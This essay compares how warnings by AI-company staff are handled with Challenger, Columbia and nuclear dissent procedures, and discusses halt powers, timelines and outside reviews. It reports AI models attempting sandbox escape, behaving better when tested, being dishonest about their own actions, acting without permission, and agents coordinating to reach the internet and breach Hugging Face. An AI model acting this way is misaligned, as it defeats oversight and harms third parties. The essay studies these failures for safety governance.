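Boisjoly could point to black grease on a recovered booster, and his colleagues could measure how slowly cold rubber sprang back. Nobody can test human extinction in a laboratory. Robinson argued that current tests cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely after release. Hastings-Woodhouse adds a problem that the rocket engineers did not have, which is that some models can tell when they are being tested and might behave better then.

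For smaller failures, AI companies have better data than Thiokol had. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight, while an AI company can run a test thousands of times. Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5 per cent of test runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one attempt in 100 runs is about 78 per cent. OpenAI's researchers also had measurements when they objected to GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty about its own actions, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to thezvi's account of reporting in The Wall Street Journal.

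In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling such systems "rogue". She blames faulty reward functions, the scoring rules used in training, and poor understanding of the limits of sandboxes. If she is right, the Hugging Face breach was an ordinary engineering failure and the older industries' methods suit it well. But those methods cannot convert a 1.5 per cent escape rate into the chance of a catastrophe. Each new model also needs fresh measurements, while the shuttle's joint stayed much the same from flight to flight.

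### Outsiders, regulators and professional bodies

When OpenAI disclosed the breach, David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, said he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk", according to Common Dreams. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and had no part in it. Airline passengers, by contrast, choose to fly, though those who boarded a 737 MAX knew as little about MCAS as the Challenger crew knew about O-rings.

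People who live near a nuclear plant do not individually consent to its risks, so lack of individual consent does not by itself set AI apart. But a regulator answerable to elected politicians decides on their behalf and can refuse the plant a licence, whereas no American agency licenses AI models. After talks at the White House, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

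Regulators and professional bodies often failed dissenters in the older industries too. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own inspectors, and IEEE closed its ethics hotline after a year. But a regulator that is willing to act can stop a launch, and AI employees have no such regulator to call. OceanGate, which declined certification and launched anyway, is the closest earlier parallel.

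People disagree about how to fill the gap. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports, though it would be judging its own founders. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law that lets a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replied that everything would then depend on the regulator, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules, according to Freedom Bunker. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a distraction. He said that unsafe labs should shut down and that companies already face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do. Because liability applies after the harm, it helps dissenters mainly by giving company lawyers a reason to read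 their memos.

### What staff can bargain with

Boisjoly felt that his industry had blackballed him. But a well-known AI researcher who falls out with one company can often join another, and the companies know it. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He claims the other companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice to please Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what applicants want.

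AI staff who resign can also be heard. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Mint, and the same week Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering a slowdown, perhaps alongside other companies. The two events may be unrelated, since Altman had been talking about pacing since July. Hirschman's point that organisations lose their most worried people first still applies. Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but found that nearly impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving.

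Owning shares, however, gives employees a reason not to disclose safety concerns. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News. A public share price makes it easier for employees to estimate how much they would lose by speaking out. An employee with $4 million in stock who expects a public warning to lower the price by 5 per cent would expect to lose $200,000, and colleagues with shares would lose in proportion. Thiokol's engineers had salaries to protect, but probably few had fortunes tied to the next launch. Contractors and junior staff at AI companies probably have neither the shares nor the rival job offers, so the older cases are a better guide for them.

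### How much time there was

Staff at AI companies may have much less time to be heard than Boisjoly did:

| What people knew | Days until the harm |
|---|---|
| Boisjoly warns Lund about the joint, 31 July 1985 | 181 |
| An OpenAI team sees agents reach the internet, around 26 May 2026 | 46 |
| Analysts spot the foam strike on Columbia, 17 January 2003 | 15 |
| A security tool alerts OpenAI, 27 June 2026 | 14 |
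| OpenAI finds that somebody has administrator control of a service, 5 July 2026 | 6 |
| Thiokol's engineers advise against launching, 27 January 1986 | Less than 1 |

The OpenAI figures run to 11 July, when the intrusion at Hugging Face began. OpenAI dates the team's observation only to "around the same time" as the events of 26 May, so the 46-day figure could be off by a few days.

Suppose an OpenAI employee had been able to use the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent procedure and had filed on 26 May. Under the old target of 135 business days, an answer would have been due in December. Under the target in place since March 2026, 11 to 21 business days, it would have been due by 25 June at the latest, 16 days before the intrusion. If the employee had filed on Saturday 27 June, even the 11-day target would have run to 14 July, the day after the agents finished. Under OpenAI's own policy,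 even an update on a misconduct report filed that day would not have been due until 27 July.

A May filing would also have had to be persuasive. The team could have reported that agents were leaving one another notes and reaching the internet without permission, but not that they would attack Hugging Face. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, told Reuters that the activity on 13 May was a "clear warning sign", but she said this after the breach, and nobody at OpenAI had seen the activity at the time.

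Columbia is therefore a better guide to the June alert than Boisjoly's memo. A rescue was feasible for only about a week, and NASA spent that week arguing over pictures. When time is that short, the work has to stop before the argument starts.

Voluntary delays by companies could create some of the missing time. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. That is ten working days, while the nuclear regulator's fastest target is 11. Amodei wants Congress to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, which would leave time for a panel and probably an appeal.

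### Importing other industries' procedures

Hastings-Woodhouse makes the most extensive proposal for borrowing practices from other industries, for a hypothetical government project to build advanced AI. The project would have a dissent procedure modelled on the nuclear regulator's and a faster power for emergencies, partly modelled on Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Any technical employee could halt a training run through one designated person, but would have to justify the halt within the hour. Longer halts would need approval from progressively more senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

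She concedes that an employee could use the power for sabotage. False alarms are the more everyday worry, but keeping the first halt short mostly addresses it. If 500 employees each stopped the same run by mistake once every two years, there would be 250 false alarms a year. One-hour halts would take up less than 3 per cent of the year, whereas with two-week halts the run would never finish.

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing work goes some way towards this, but it responds to monitoring alerts. An employee worried about something the monitors do not flag still needs the cord.

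Her proposal would be less effective in a private company. She points out that a government project with no domestic rivals could fix one set of limits and keep to them; competition, however, would tempt companies to loosen theirs. The nuclear procedure is also designed for dissenters who work for the regulator, which earns nothing by granting approval.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines another practice that AI companies could borrow from other industries. Nuclear power, aviation and finance all use outside reviewers to check whether companies follow their own rules. Employees sometimes tell these reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers, which would help when a warning has stalled. But staff may also censor themselves in front of a reviewer, and the reviewer may leak information.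 Somebody at Amazon Web Services spotted a weakness during a security review and later used it to get into Capital One's customer data. Homewood and colleagues think companies can manage the risk of leaks by tracking what reviewers read and vetting them like new staff.

When leadership has deprioritised a warning, the main limit of a compliance review is that the reviewer checks whether the company followed its safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. An executive who accepted weak monitoring would pass the review if the framework required nothing better.

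### Which lessons carry over

The advice about how managers behave near a deadline applies unchanged to AI companies, because that behaviour has little to do with the technology. A warning should still go in writing to a named risk owner with a request for a decision. The public does not know who answered the two employees' emails, and a signed risk acceptance would at least have made that clear inside the company. Taking the warning to somebody outside the project matters as much as it did in 1986, as does putting an anomaly in the right category, since the category determines who hears about it.

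Other lessons need altering. At Thiokol, managers should have had to show that launching was safe. At an AI company, the people running a test should have to show that it is safe to continue, because harm can occur before any launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a step in that direction, with safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and a review before a model moves to the next stage. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anybody can yet write a full safety case for much more capable systems, so applying the standard strictly would sometimes mean stopping. A company that intends to continue will be tempted to accept a weak safety case.

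A limit on O-ring erosion, once agreed, could stand for years, but a limit on a model's escape attempts has to be checked again for every new model, preferably with tests that the model is unlikely to recognise. Staff also need access to the logs, or they will have nothing to report. No inspector can refuse an AI company a licence. The nearest substitute is an outside evaluator with access to the company, who can publish findings but usually cannot stop anything.

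Some lessons do not apply at all. Advice to take an overruled warning to the licensing authority is useless where none exists. The older engineers' fear that resigning would end their careers does not apply to a researcher whom three rivals would hire. The most important lesson that fails is to learn from accidents, which nuclear power and aviation relied on most. Both industries became safe partly by investigating accidents and changing the rules, but that works for AI only while accidents are as survivable as the one at Hugging Face. If the worst predictions are right, an AI accident could leave nobody to investigate it, so only investigations of smaller failures can change anything.
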